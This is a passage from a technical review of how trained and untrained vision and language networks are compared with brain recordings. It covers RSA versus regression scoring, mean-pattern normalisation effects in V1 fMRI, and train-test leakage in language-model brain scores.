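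Comparisons within each architecture avoid this problem. Training on ImageNet improved the standard AlexNet's match to IT in six of the seven layers. In the modified AlexNet, training with labels lowered the match in four layers and left the last two unchanged. The modified network has the edge filter both before and after training, so the filter alone can't explain the drop. Batch normalisation might explain it, since it is almost inactive in an untrained network. After training, the modified network also classified only 35.9% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, compared with 56.55% for the standard AlexNet. None of the networks reached the noise ceiling.

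### Training and fitting together

Two architectures are too few to tell whether such a result is typical. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, tested nine, ranging from 8 to 201 layers. The brain data came from 24 people who looked at 62 colour pictures of faces, objects and places. The controls were networks with re-randomised weights that had the same mean and standard deviation in each layer as the trained weights.

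Standard RSA treats all units alike, so a network with the right features in the wrong proportions can score badly. Storrs and colleagues scored each network with and without fitting. For the fitted version, they ran 3,020 other photographs through each layer and found the 100 directions along which its activity varied most. They computed a table of distances between the 62 pictures for each direction, then used regression to find the non-negative weights that made the sum of these 100 tables best match the table for IT. In both the fitted and unfitted versions, a further regression combined the layers. Every test used people and pictures not used in the fitting.

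The scores below are averages over the nine architectures, as shares of the explainable variance in the ranked distances between pictures:

| | Features unfitted | Features fitted to IT |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Trained weights | 0.19 | 0.48 |

Training adds 0.07 to the score without fitting and 0.27 with fitting. The trained networks evidently contain features that help to predict IT, but training on object recognition doesn't make those features as prominent as they are in the brain. The random networks contain less that the regression can use. The cut-off at 100 directions could have lowered their scores if random layers spread their information over many weak directions. To test this, Storrs and colleagues varied the number of directions from 1 to 3,000 in Mobilenet, whose untrained version had the lowest unfitted score. Both the trained and the untrained version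 stopped improving by about 50.

A study that used only unfitted RSA could have reported a near tie between trained and untrained networks. In comparisons of single layers, only five of the nine architectures had a layer where the trained network was significantly better, even without correcting for the number of tests. The unfitted scores are also small in absolute terms. The squared correlation at the noise ceiling was about 0.16, so scores of 0.12 and 0.19 correspond to correlations of roughly 0.14 and 0.17 with the brain data. With 62 pictures, a difference that small is hard to detect in a single network.

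Across the nine architectures, the untrained score was also a poor predictor of how useful an architecture would be after training. The correlation between untrained and trained scores was 0.49 before fitting and 0.07 after. Mobilenet scored worst among the untrained networks before fitting, but best among the trained networks after fitting.

### Widening an untrained network

Storrs and colleagues randomised networks whose widths engineers had chosen with training in mind. In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) designed networks for use without training. They built dozens from three families (convolutional networks, fully connected networks and transformers), left the weights random, and varied the width of the last layer. They fitted only a linear mapping from that layer to the brain data, which came from V4 and IT in macaques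 and from fMRI in people.

The convolutional networks predicted the brain data best when pooling reduced the spatial grid and additional filters increased the number of channels, both in the same network. A channel is one filter's map of outputs. For example, a layer with 64 channels on a 28 by 28 grid has 50,176 outputs, the same number as a layer with 1,024 channels on a 7 by 7 grid. The second layer has less detail about position but many more random features at each position. Pooling adds tolerance to small shifts, and the additional features give the regression more to combine.

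Widening helped the fully connected networks and the transformers much less, and it did little for convolutional networks with selected components removed. The theory of wide random layers suggests why it helped fully connected networks so little. In the wide limit, the regression can use only how similar the images are pixel by pixel. More units bring the network closer to that limit but add no information about how the pixels are arranged. A wide convolutional network with pooling approaches a different limit, in which two photographs are similar if they have similar patches in roughly the same places. This kind of similarity is probably much closer to how visual cortex responds.

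According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, the best of these untrained networks came "strikingly close" to classic pretrained models, so they still fell somewhat short. The networks differ in width as well as training, since classic pretrained networks have far fewer channels in their last layers than a deliberately widened one. A wide network can therefore make up for much of its lack of training by giving the regression many more features. To measure what training adds, one would train the same wide architecture and compare it with its randomly initialized version.

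The readout also affects the result. If the last layer has 50,176 outputs, the regression fits 50,176 weights to brain data for every voxel or recording site. The complete model has therefore learned from thousands of brain responses, although the network itself has never learned from an image. A pretrained network gets the same kind of readout, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the result only shows what a linear readout can extract, and a wide random layer may hold that information in a form quite unlike the brain's. In *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary on the study, Wang and Ponce (2025) draw the modest conclusion that structure alone can help explain the alignment.

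### Selecting an architecture with brain data

Kazemian and colleagues varied a few properties by hand, while Kuhn et al. used an automated search. The search began with random stacks of convolution and pooling layers. It gave each candidate ten different sets of random weights and fitted a ridge regression to predict fMRI responses from the last layer. The responses came from five people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and were to 872 photographs that all of them had seen. A candidate's fitness was the average correlation between its predictions and held-out responses. The search then deleted the worse half of the candidates, refilled the population by altering and recombining the survivors, and repeated this for 100 generations.

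The search for IT produced a nine-layer network. The table gives its scores in IT beside those of three standard networks, as percentages of the lower noise ceiling:

| Architecture | Regression, random weights | Regression, trained | RSA, random weights | RSA, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.29 | 1.12 | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| CORnet-S | 0.65 | 1.13 | 0.33 | 1.09 |
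| Evolved for IT | 1.92 | 1.04 | 0.43 | 1.18 |

The evolved random networks score higher than pretrained classifiers under regression but not under RSA, although the paper's abstract claims they do under both. Under RSA, the evolved network with random weights scores 0.43, while the four trained networks score between 0.85 and 1.18.

Kuhn et al. acknowledge the weak RSA results in their discussion and suggest that the search favoured regression because it used regression scores as its measure of fitness. They tested six architectures against each of V2, V4 and IT. Training raised the RSA score in all 18 comparisons and lowered the regression score in 16.

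The trained networks were also a weak comparison. They were trained for only seven passes through CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten categories. Learning to separate those categories may have made them discard detail that a regression could have used to predict brain activity. These results therefore can't show that random weights outperform ImageNet training, even when regression is used for scoring.

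The search could count as a form of learning, depending on the definition, because it repeatedly measures an error against data and keeps the changes that reduce it, as training does. The data are brain responses, so the resulting architecture contains information about the brain. Three separate runs for each area produced the same architecture apart from small differences in stride (the step between neighbouring filter positions), which suggests that the brain data largely determined the outcome. The paper does not describe a separate set of photographs, unused in the search, for the final comparison.

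The amount of information is small, however. A convolution layer in this search has 9 possible filter sizes, 4 strides and 449 possible numbers of filters, or 16,164 combinations. Choosing one takes about 14 bits, so nine layers take at most about 126 bits. By comparison, AlexNet has 61 million trained weights. The evolved networks are thus good evidence that a short description of an architecture can improve a regression score without learned weights, but not that the score arises without fitting to the brain. Biological evolution is loosely similar, since it too could select a wiring plan that works before an animal has seen anything.

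### The gap along the visual pathway

With full ImageNet training and a regression readout, the benefit of training grows from early to late visual areas. Replacing VGG-16's trained weights with random ones lowers the median correlation by only 0.009 for 166 V1 neurons in two macaques, and the loss in human V1 is about 0.01. The loss is 0.132 for 168 recording sites in macaque IT, and 0.138 and 0.176 in VO1 and VO2, two human areas further along the pathway than V1. Three other convolutional networks, ResNet-50, Inception and DenseNet, show a similar pattern.

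VGG-16's prediction of IT improves almost steadily during training, but its prediction of V1 gets worse after the first pass through ImageNet and recovers only when training is complete. A briefly trained network can therefore predict V1 worse than it did before training, even though it recognises objects better. This may partly explain why seven passes through CIFAR-10 lowered so many of the regression scores in the architecture search.

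In small networks with two or four layers, random filters followed by ReLU and pooling predict V1 significantly better than the same arrangement with other activation functions, including tanh and purely linear units. More generally, random networks predict V1 better when they compute more complex non-linear functions, but this relation is much weaker for IT. An untrained network's architecture already supplies the non-linearity and pooling that help predict V1, whereas predicting IT seems to require particular weights.

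DINOv3, a family of image models from Meta that learns from unlabelled photographs, comes to resemble the brain in a similar order. Its activity resembles that of the sensory cortices early in training, but matches late visual areas and prefrontal cortex only after considerably more training. The regions it matches last are those that expand most during human development and whose activity changes most slowly. Larger models and those trained on more human-centred photographs also resemble the brain more, and seven other models show the same trends.

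Unlike VGG-16's scores, DINOv3's scores for early visual areas rise at the start of training. The likely reason is that DINOv3's main models are transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about space than convolutional networks. They may have to learn some of the local structure that an untrained convolutional network already has. If so, a transformer has a lower untrained baseline for early visual cortex and gains more from training, even if both trained models reach the same score.

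### Object dimensions that trained networks share

These results suggest that training adds something specific to late visual areas. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried to identify it in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 vision models and used each model's second-to-last layer to compute how similar every pair of photographs was. They then broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions, each giving every photograph a score of zero or more. One dimension might give high scores to animals and another to red things.

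A dimension counts as universal if similar ones recur in many other models. People who looked at the top photographs for each dimension could interpret nearly all of the most universal dimensions, which mostly concerned kinds of object. They found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal ones. Mahner and colleagues also used ridge regression to predict recordings from IT in two macaques from each model's dimensions. Models with more universal dimensions predicted IT better, with a correlation of 0.74 across models.

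Untrained networks scored 0.162 on this IT test, against 0.355 for trained ones. Their dimensions were barely more universal than chance, and universality had almost no relation to IT prediction among them (r = 0.06). This correlation is less informative than it looks, because universality is defined by agreement with a set of almost entirely trained models. Untrained networks therefore cluster near the bottom of the scale, and the narrow spread makes a relation hard to detect. The difference in IT scores isn't affected by this clustering.

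The method also puts random networks at a disadvantage by giving the regression only 50 features, all from one late layer, so a network can't benefit from having a very large number of units. Width was the main source of the untrained networks' success in Kazemian and colleagues' experiment. Both results can be correct, because a very wide random layer contains enough varied features for a regression to approximate IT responses, while the 50 dimensions that best summarise an ordinary random network's similarities are largely unrelated to object categories.

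Mahner and colleagues also provide evidence that the task a network learns matters, in addition to whether it has been trained at all. They compared 25 networks with the same architecture and training photographs but different tasks. Networks that had learned to classify objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those that had learned tasks such as removing noise. They also tested nine models that had received additional training to match human judgements of similarity. This training made eight of the nine more universal, and IT prediction improved too. Each model's architecture stayed the same, so it can't explain the change.

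Trained networks also predict recordings from inside the human brain better than untrained ones. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) tested 14 networks, including image models, language models and models that combine both, each with pretrained and random weights. The recordings came from electrodes in the brains of seven epilepsy patients, aged 4 to 19, as they watched feature films. The trained models predicted activity better at all 278 electrodes in the comparison, with correlations 0.107 higher on average. The electrodes covered many brain regions, so the result is not specific to visual cortex.

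*Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* used continuous stretches of film for training and testing, which probably helped to separate trained networks from random ones. Neighbouring moments in a film look alike and evoke similar brain activity, so if an analyst assigns moments to the training and test sets at random, many test moments have a near-copy in the training set. Any network that preserves the similarity between images, including a random one, can then score well. Using continuous stretches removes most of these near-copies.

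### Brain area, architecture and the choice of competitor

The value of training depends on brain area, but V1 is less settled than the VGG-16 results suggest. Storrs and colleagues repeated their analysis in V1 and found that training significantly improved the match across the nine architectures. The 2016 comparison had found the opposite for one architecture. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* also found an untrained advantage in its original analysis, and the advantage remained after the batch-normalisation statistics were recalibrated. Training seems to add so little in V1 that the architecture, the metric and the control can determine whether the trained or untrained network scores higher. A high V1 score is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned anything brain-like.

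In IT, the evidence that training helps is stronger, and the exceptions have identifiable features. Kazemian and colleagues used unusually wide networks, while Kuhn et al. selected their architectures using brain data and compared them with networks that had little training. The modified AlexNet is the strongest exception, because full ImageNet training lowered its match to IT with the architecture held fixed. However, that result comes from one network compared on 92 pictures, and batch normalisation may be a confound. Across the nine architectures that Storrs and colleagues tested, training improved the match to IT on average, and it helped most when a regression could reweight the features.

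The conclusions a comparison can support depend on which trained network is used. Comparing a specially designed random network with an older pretrained one shows how high a score architecture and a fitted readout can reach together, but the pretrained network may score well below the best that training can achieve. For IT, the best score is still rising, as the gains from larger DINOv3 models and from training on human judgements indicate.

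## How data normalisation can reverse the ranking

How researchers normalise brain data can determine whether a trained or an untrained network scores higher in V1. In 2026 Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher in Switzerland, reported that an untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one. That November he traced the untrained network's advantage to the way he had normalised the brain data.

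### The disappearing advantage

Leutenegger's main network is small, with three convolutional layers. He trained it on 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, each 32 pixels wide, until it classified about 75% of new ones correctly, and compared five trained copies with five untrained ones. The brain data were three people's fMRI responses to 720 photographs of objects, each shown once, from the public THINGS dataset. He averaged the output of each of the 32 filters in the network's first layer over the whole image, then compared the resulting 32 numbers per image with the V1 voxel responses, using RSA with correlation distance.

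*Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1* (2026), the first version of Leutenegger's work, reported a tie between an untrained network and one trained with backpropagation, the standard way of computing weight changes. With images shrunk to 32 pixels, the untrained network scored 0.071 and the trained one 0.072. A later version used 224-pixel images, and the untrained network scored 0.053 against 0.022. Leutenegger then attributed the untrained network's advantage to image size in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), because the difference grew steadily from −0.001 at 32 pixels to +0.030 at 224. He tested four possible mechanisms, and none explained the growth. He no longer stands by the advantage or its dependence on image size, and his revised papers refer readers to the November analysis.

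Leutenegger found that RSA and ridge regression ranked the networks differently. On the same 501 V1 voxels of one person, with the same 32 numbers per image, the untrained network was ahead by 0.028 under RSA and behind by 0.029 under regression. Neither the choice of voxels nor the cross-validation split explained the disagreement. But when he standardised each of the 32 units to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the images, the untrained network fell behind under RSA too, by 0.015. Something in the units' average levels had favoured the untrained network under RSA.

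### A profile that every image shares

Some voxels respond strongly to almost any picture and others weakly. *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* (Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues, 2013) notes that noise alone can cause such differences. Averaging each voxel's response across images gives a profile that is part of every image's pattern unless the analyst subtracts it.

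A small example shows how much this matters for correlation distance. Suppose two images evoke the patterns (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) in three voxels. The patterns are exact opposites, so they correlate at −1 and their correlation distance is 2. Now add the profile (10, 0, −10) to both, which gives (11, −1, −10) and (9, 1, −10). Each pattern still sums to zero, so the correlation is

$$r = \frac{11 \times 9 + (-1) \times 1 + (-10) \times (-10)}{\sqrt{222 \times 182}} = \frac{198}{201.0} \approx 0.985$$

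The correlation distance has fallen from 2 to 0.015, although the difference between the two patterns is still (2, −2, 0). Their Euclidean (straight-line) distance is 2.83 in both cases.

If the profile made all pairs of images equally similar, it would do little harm, since RSA uses only the order of the distances. But images follow the profile to different degrees. A photograph with strong contrast drives V1 hard and evokes a pattern close to the profile. A faint one evokes a weaker response, in which noise and image-specific activity make up a larger share. Let *g*ᵢ be the cosine between image *i*'s pattern and the average pattern. If the parts that don't follow the profile are unrelated from image to image, two patterns correlate at about *g*ᵢ*g*ⱼ. When both values are close to 1, their distance is

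$$1 - g_i g_j \approx 2 - g_i - g_j$$

Suppose *g* is 0.95 for two vivid images and 0.70 for two faint ones. The distance is about 0.10 between the vivid images, 0.34 between a vivid and a faint one, and 0.51 between the faint ones. The RDM then ranks pairs mostly by how strongly the images drive the region, regardless of what they show.

Leutenegger measured how far this had happened by correlating each RDM with a table of the sums 2 − *g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ. For V1 in the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), the rank correlation was 0.88 for the raw data and 0.07 after he normalised each voxel within each scanning session. In the raw data, *g* was higher for images with more contrast energy, a measure of how strongly an image activates a set of edge filters.

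Networks also have a shared profile, because ReLU outputs are never negative and a unit with a high average tends to be high for every image. The correlation between a network's RDM for the NSD images and the table of its own amplitudes was 0.56 for the untrained network and only 0.21 for the trained one. The raw brain RDM and the untrained network's RDM therefore both largely reflect amplitude, which raises their agreement.

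The untrained network was no better than the trained one at identifying the images that drive V1 strongly. Its values of *g* correlated with the brain's at 0.189, and the trained network's at 0.187. When Leutenegger removed the amplitude pattern from the brain's and the networks' RDMs, the untrained network's lead in raw NSD data fell from 0.116 to −0.009, and it led in none of the eight people. Removing the differences |*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ| instead of the amplitude pattern left a lead of 0.048. This correction misses much of the effect because two equally faint images have a difference of zero, but correlation distance puts them far apart.

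### Why regression is unaffected

Each voxel's regression includes an intercept, a constant that it adds to every prediction. In the three-voxel example, suppose a network feature is 1 for one image and −1 for the other. Without the profile, the fitted slopes for the three voxels are 1, −1 and 0, and the intercepts are all 0. Adding the profile changes the intercepts to 10, 0 and −10 but doesn't change the slopes. The regression score is a correlation across images within one voxel, so a constant offset doesn't affect it. RSA's correlation distance is computed across voxels, so offsets that differ between voxels do affect it and can dominate the result.

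The regression was also Leutenegger's main planned analysis. He fixed the layer, the voxels and the cross-validation scheme in advance, and averaged the first layer's outputs over coarser and finer grids. The trained network scored higher at every grid size in both datasets. In THINGS its lead grew from 0.021 with a single cell for the whole picture to 0.045 with an 8 by 8 grid, and every pair of trained and untrained copies showed it. In NSD the lead grew from 0.017 to 0.070 and appeared in all eight people.

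### Testing the explanation in two datasets

In the original THINGS analysis, Leutenegger had standardised each voxel over all 9,840 trials of the experiment. This did not remove the profile common to the 720 images, because they all came from a single session. If a voxel's average in that session was above its average for the whole experiment, the excess remained in all 720 patterns. Subtracting the session's average profile reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. When the data were corrected only for shifts between scanner runs within the session, the lead was 0.035.

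NSD offered a stronger test. Its documentation recommends standardising each voxel within each session, and with the data treated this way the trained network led slightly. If the common profile was responsible, the untrained network should pull ahead once the profile was back in the data. Leutenegger recorded this prediction before downloading the raw responses, and it held in all eight people. The table gives the untrained network's RSA score minus the trained network's, for single presentations of each image:

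| Images | Raw data | Standardised over all trials | Standardised within session |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS, 720 images from one session | +0.100 | +0.030 | +0.005 |
| THINGS, 100 test images over 12 sessions | +0.078 | 0.000 | −0.007 |
| NSD, 515 images over 30 sessions | +0.116 | −0.012 | −0.012 |

If the data are standardised over all trials, the untrained network keeps its lead only for images from one session. When presentations are spread over many sessions, the average over the experiment is close to the average over the analysed trials, so standardising removes most of the profile.

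The effect also depends on the network's profile. With raw brain data but standardised network units, the difference was only +0.002 for the 720 THINGS images and −0.004 in NSD. Standardising the network units alone could therefore remove most of the untrained advantage.

Leutenegger also checked how the result varied across a wider set of reasonable analyses. He combined four treatments of the network's units (unchanged, centred, rescaled, or both), three distance measures (correlation, cosine and Euclidean) and three treatments of the voxels. These give 36 combinations but only 28 distinct analyses, because centring cannot change a Euclidean distance. In THINGS, the 95% interval for the difference was above zero in 5 analyses, favouring the untrained network, below zero in 9, and included zero in 14. In NSD with standard normalisation, no analysis favoured the untrained network, 13 favoured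 the trained one and 15 were inconclusive. With raw NSD data, only one analysis favoured the untrained network, the combination he had used in his earlier papers.

The trained network's lead in NSD also appears in architectures other than his small network. He tested six standard ImageNet architectures, including AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, using the original RSA procedure with standard normalisation. In all six, the trained version scored higher than the untrained one on average over the eight people, by between 0.005 and 0.057.

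This mechanism can't explain every good score from an untrained network. Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner got theirs with a fitted linear mapping, where an intercept would absorb a common profile. Truzzi and Cusack used RSA, so a common profile could have affected their comparison. Rerunning the comparison with centred voxels and centred network units would show whether it did.

### Brightness and contrast as competitors

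The trained network's win under regression says less about learning than it might seem to. Leutenegger ran the same regression on his simple features, luminance and local contrast. With a 4 by 4 grid they provide 32 numbers per image, against 512 from the network's first layer. The scores below are correlations for the median V1 voxel, averaged over people:

| Dataset | Luminance and contrast | Trained network | Untrained network |
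|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 0.106 | 0.086 | 0.043 |
| NSD | 0.417 | 0.395 | 0.342 |

The simple features beat the trained network in each of the 11 people and, on average, at every grid size. But they lost to both networks in a region that responds to objects, so they are not a good model of visual cortex in general. A simple feature can also match an untrained network under RSA. In THINGS, Leutenegger found that a single number per image, its mean luminance, scored 0.054 against V1, while the untrained network scored 0.053.

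The networks probably have information about brightness and contrast, since their first layer receives the pixels directly. But with only 515 or 720 images, a regression can estimate 32 weights more reliably than 512. Part of the trained network's lead over the untrained one could likewise come from representing brightness and contrast in a form that is easier for the regression to use.

In THINGS, adding the trained network's features to the simple ones lowered the score from 0.106 to 0.090 when all features shared one penalty. Leutenegger then tried banded ridge regression, but in some fits the combined model still did worse than the simple features alone, by more than the small tolerance he had set in advance. He therefore drew no conclusion about the network's unique variance.

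### What the analysis leaves open

The November paper has one author, and its main evidence comes from one layer of a small network. Each of the six larger architectures had only one set of trained weights. The networks score far below the noise ceiling on both datasets, and THINGS has data from only three people, with regression scores near zero for one of them.

Leutenegger planned the analyses carefully, but he did not register the plan for the regression publicly, and he had already seen part of the THINGS results when he ran it. He carried out the RSA analyses one after another and wrote the rules for later steps after seeing earlier results. Of the 88 predictions he recorded and evaluated, 24 failed. Some failed narrowly. For example, he predicted that at least 14 of the 28 NSD analyses would favour the trained network, and 13 did. Other failures ruled out explanations he had considered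 plausible. He expected the untrained network's amplitudes to match the brain's better in all three THINGS participants, but they did so in only one. He also expected that controlling for luminance and contrast would reduce the THINGS lead to 0.010 or less, but it stayed at 0.016. The prediction about raw NSD data deserves the most weight, because he made it before he had the data and it could easily have failed.

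The common profile accounts for the NSD reversal much more completely than for the THINGS result, part of which remains unexplained. In THINGS, under Euclidean distance with unstandardised network units, the untrained network leads by 0.023 however the voxels are normalised, and it leads in all three people. Subtracting a common profile can't change Euclidean distances, so it can't explain this lead. A lead of 0.021 also remains in the raw THINGS data after the amplitude pattern is removed from both RDMs. Neither lead appears in NSD. The datasets differ in many ways, including their pictures, which are mostly isolated objects in THINGS and whole scenes in NSD.

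### Does removing the mean discard information?

Subtracting the profile is controversial, and the debate is confusing because "removing the mean" can refer to two operations. *mean pattern subtraction confusion* (2018), a post on an fMRI analysis blog, distinguishes them using a table with one row per trial and one column per voxel. Subtracting each column's average removes the profile, which can change correlations between patterns but doesn't affect Euclidean distances. Subtracting each row's average removes the region's overall response to that trial's stimulus. This can change Euclidean distances but not correlations, because a correlation already ignores each pattern's average.

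Garrido and colleagues advise against subtracting column averages in most cases. They argue that the average pattern is a poor estimate of what all stimuli have in common, because it also contains the responses specific to each stimulus. Subtracting it makes every pattern depend on which other stimuli were in the experiment. They simulated responses to faces and houses in two halves of a dataset. Before subtraction, the face patterns correlated at 0.7 between halves and all other pairs at 0.3. After subtraction, the house patterns looked as consistent between halves as the face patterns. Within each half, faces and houses correlated at exactly −1, as any two different patterns do once their average is subtracted.

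The side effect of subtracting the average pattern shrinks as the number of stimuli grows. If *n* patterns are unrelated and equally strong, the subtraction gives each pair a correlation of −1/(*n* − 1), which is −1 for two patterns and about −0.0014 for 720. An unbalanced selection of images can still distort similarities in a large set. If most of the images show animals, the average contains much of the response to animals, and subtracting it changes how similar the other images appear.

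A more serious danger is that subtracting the average pattern can make different brain codes look alike. In simulations of two hypothetical codes for tilted gratings, one code had a separate pattern for each tilt, and the other had the same pattern for left and right tilts of the same size. In one example, the ranks of the two codes' RDMs shared 7% of their variance before subtraction and 96% after it, so a researcher could easily mistake one code for the other. A pattern's direction from the resting baseline may carry information about how neurons are tuned. After subtraction, direction is measured from the average pattern instead, which depends on the choice of stimuli.

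Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Framed RSA*, argue for keeping a different mean, the row average, which is a region's average response to each stimulus. Standard RSA discards this average, although it helps to reveal what the region does. Their method adds two artificial patterns to the stimulus set, one of zeros and one with the same value in every voxel. The distances from a stimulus to these two patterns together determine its average response, so the RDM now includes that information. On NSD data from 14 visual regions, the method was better than standard RSA at recognising the same region in different people. Overall response strength is therefore a real property of a region and can be worth keeping.

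Some evidence also favours subtraction. *Simple but robust improvement in multivoxel pattern classification* (Lee and Kable, 2018) showed that common ways of estimating single-trial responses create false shifts shared by all trials in a scanner run. Subtracting each voxel's average over the run cancelled these shifts and made the patterns easier to classify. A common profile can therefore be partly an artefact of the estimation.

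The debate doesn't justify the untrained network's advantage. V1 responds more strongly to some images than to others, and a researcher may want a model to reproduce this. The direct test is to compare response strengths image by image, and the trained and untrained networks tied on that test. Correlation distance with the profile left in gives amplitude a very large weight, which the analyst may not have intended, so the network whose RDM is more dominated by amplitude scores higher.

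### What to report

Leutenegger recommends centring or standardising voxels, either within each session or over the images in the analysis. He also recommends reporting how the ranking changes with this choice and with centring the network's units. For an untrained network with batch normalisation, the report should also state where the normalisation statistics came from. He asks for a noise ceiling, simple baselines such as luminance and contrast, and a second dataset that was acquired and normalised differently.

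He also advises against showing several people the images in the same order. Two of the three THINGS participants saw the same sequence, so order effects could make their brain responses look more alike than the images alone would.

He suggests checking claims about which model ranks higher with a small set of alternative analyses that vary the distance measure and the normalisation. Public benchmarks could keep one fixed procedure for the main score and publish the alternative results for the leading models. He describes a brain-alignment score as "a measurement defined by the evaluation procedure", which includes the normalisation of the brain data. On that view, a benchmark's designers may have good reasons to keep a region's average response in the score, provided that they disclose it.

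## Language and speech models and the brain

In 2021, language researchers also found that untrained networks could predict brain activity. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with recordings from the brain's language network, the regions that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. The models ranged from GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector, to recurrent networks, which read word by word and update a running summary, and transformers such as GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights. The recordings came from three earlier experiments. Later studies reused them, usually under the names of the original first authors:

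| Dataset | Recording | Task | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | fMRI | Reading short passages, one sentence at a time | 384 sentences (9 people) and 243 sentences (6 people) |
| Fedorenko | Electrodes on the brain's surface | Reading eight-word sentences, one word at a time | 52 sentences (5 people) |
| Blank | fMRI | Listening to stories of about five minutes | 8 stories, 1,317 scans (5 people) |

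Schrimpf and colleagues fitted an encoding model to each layer and divided the best layer's correlation by the noise ceiling to get a brain score. Trained GPT2-XL scored close to 100% of the ceiling on the Pereira and Fedorenko datasets and 32% on the Blank dataset. The ceilings were low, with correlations of 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20 respectively. Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores (r = 0.44), but models that were better at other language tasks, such as judging grammaticality, did not. They took this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

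GPT2-XL with random weights still averaged about 51% of the ceiling. Training raised the scores of the 43 models by 53% on average, with most of the gain on the Pereira dataset. On the other two datasets, training sometimes made no difference or lowered the score. Architectures that scored well untrained also tended to score well after training (r = 0.74).

As a control, Schrimpf and colleagues gave each word a random vector as long as GPT2-XL's, with no network involved. These vectors scored below 15%, so having many features was not enough for a high score. They concluded that the transformer architecture contributes substantially to the match with the brain, and suggested that human cortex might also start with a structure that makes language quick to learn. They also speculated that a transformer with random weights computes something like a smoothed average of word vectors, and proposed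 testing models that only average these vectors.

### Neighbouring scans in the training and test data

fMRI scans taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the stimulus, because the blood response is slow and the signal also drifts. As with neighbouring moments of a film, a random split between training and test data can therefore inflate a brain score.

In the Pereira experiments, participants saw each sentence for four seconds, and the scanner took one image in the four-second gap that followed. Earlier model comparisons used shuffled splits, which assign sentences to the training and test sets at random. If the test set is a random tenth of the sentences, a test sentence from a four-sentence passage has at least one other sentence from that passage in the training set about 99.9% of the time. A regression can then do well by predicting that a scan will look like the scans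 for neighbouring sentences. A contiguous split prevents this by keeping each passage entirely in one set.

Feghhi and colleagues measured the effect with features that contain no linguistic information and encode only which sentences appeared close together. Each sentence has a value of 1 in its own column, smaller values in the columns of nearby sentences from the same passage, and 0 in the columns of sentences from other passages. In a four-sentence passage, the first sentence might have the values 1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and the second 0.6, 1, 0.6 and 0.1.

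Under shuffled splits, the features predicted brain activity better than trained GPT2-XL in both Pereira experiments. They accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second. Some of this may reflect topic rather than drift, because sentences in a passage share a topic and the features would capture any brain response to it. A shuffled split can't separate the two, so a high score under it is weak evidence that a model represents language as the brain does.

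GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored best under shuffled splits, while its middle layers scored best under contiguous ones. Across layers, scores under the two kinds of split had a correlation of −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second. A researcher who used shuffled splits to find the most brain-like layers would therefore have picked some of the layers that scored lowest under contiguous splits.

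The other two datasets had the same problem to different degrees. On Fedorenko, the features without words accounted for 56.8% of what GPT2-XL explained under shuffled splits. On Blank, the *R*² of these features was more than 100 times that of GPT2-XL. With contiguous splits, trained GPT2-XL predicted none of Blank's 60 brain regions significantly better than a constant, after correction for multiple tests. Blank therefore can't show what training adds to this model.

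Leakage also inflates the scores of untrained networks. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) compared random splits of the Pereira sentences with splits that hold out whole topics. Holding out topics halved the scores of pretrained models and reduced those of untrained models even more. With topics held out, the untrained models still scored about 50% as high as the pretrained ones, so leakage doesn't fully explain their scores.

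### Sentence length and position

Much of the remaining score may come from sentence length and position in the passage, the two simple features Feghhi and colleagues use for text. Under contiguous splits, these features had a higher average *R*² than untrained GPT2-XL, and adding the network to them lowered the score. After allowing for voxels where combining features made predictions worse, the two features accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained network explained in the first experiment and 100% in the second.

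Feghhi and colleagues also tested each voxel separately, because an average could hide a few voxels that the untrained network predicts well. Adding the untrained network significantly improved the prediction for 1.83% of voxels in the first experiment and 1.33% in the second. At the threshold they used, up to 5% could pass by chance. No voxels remained significant after correction for the number tested.

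Sentence length enters the network through its activation function. GPT2-XL uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that shrinks most negative values towards zero. If the inputs are standard normal, their average is 0 before GELU and about 0.28 after it. The next set of random weights turns this constant offset into a vector μ that is the same for every token. A token's activity is then μ plus a part εₜ that varies from token to token, and the sum over a sentence of *T* tokens is

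$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t = T\mu + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t$$

The first term grows in proportion to the length of the sentence. If the varying parts are independent, the typical size of the second grows only with the square root of the length. Going from 5 to 20 tokens therefore quadruples the first term but only doubles the typical size of the second. A regression can therefore estimate the sentence's length from how far the sum extends along μ.

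An untrained GPT2-XL encodes sentence position through its position embeddings. The network adds a vector to each token according to its place in the input, and without training these vectors are random but fixed. It reads each sentence together with the earlier sentences of its passage, so second sentences occupy similar places in every passage. If one covers tokens 11 to 21 and another covers tokens 12 to 23, the sums over their tokens share ten position vectors. The two sentences therefore produce similar activity even if they have no words in common.

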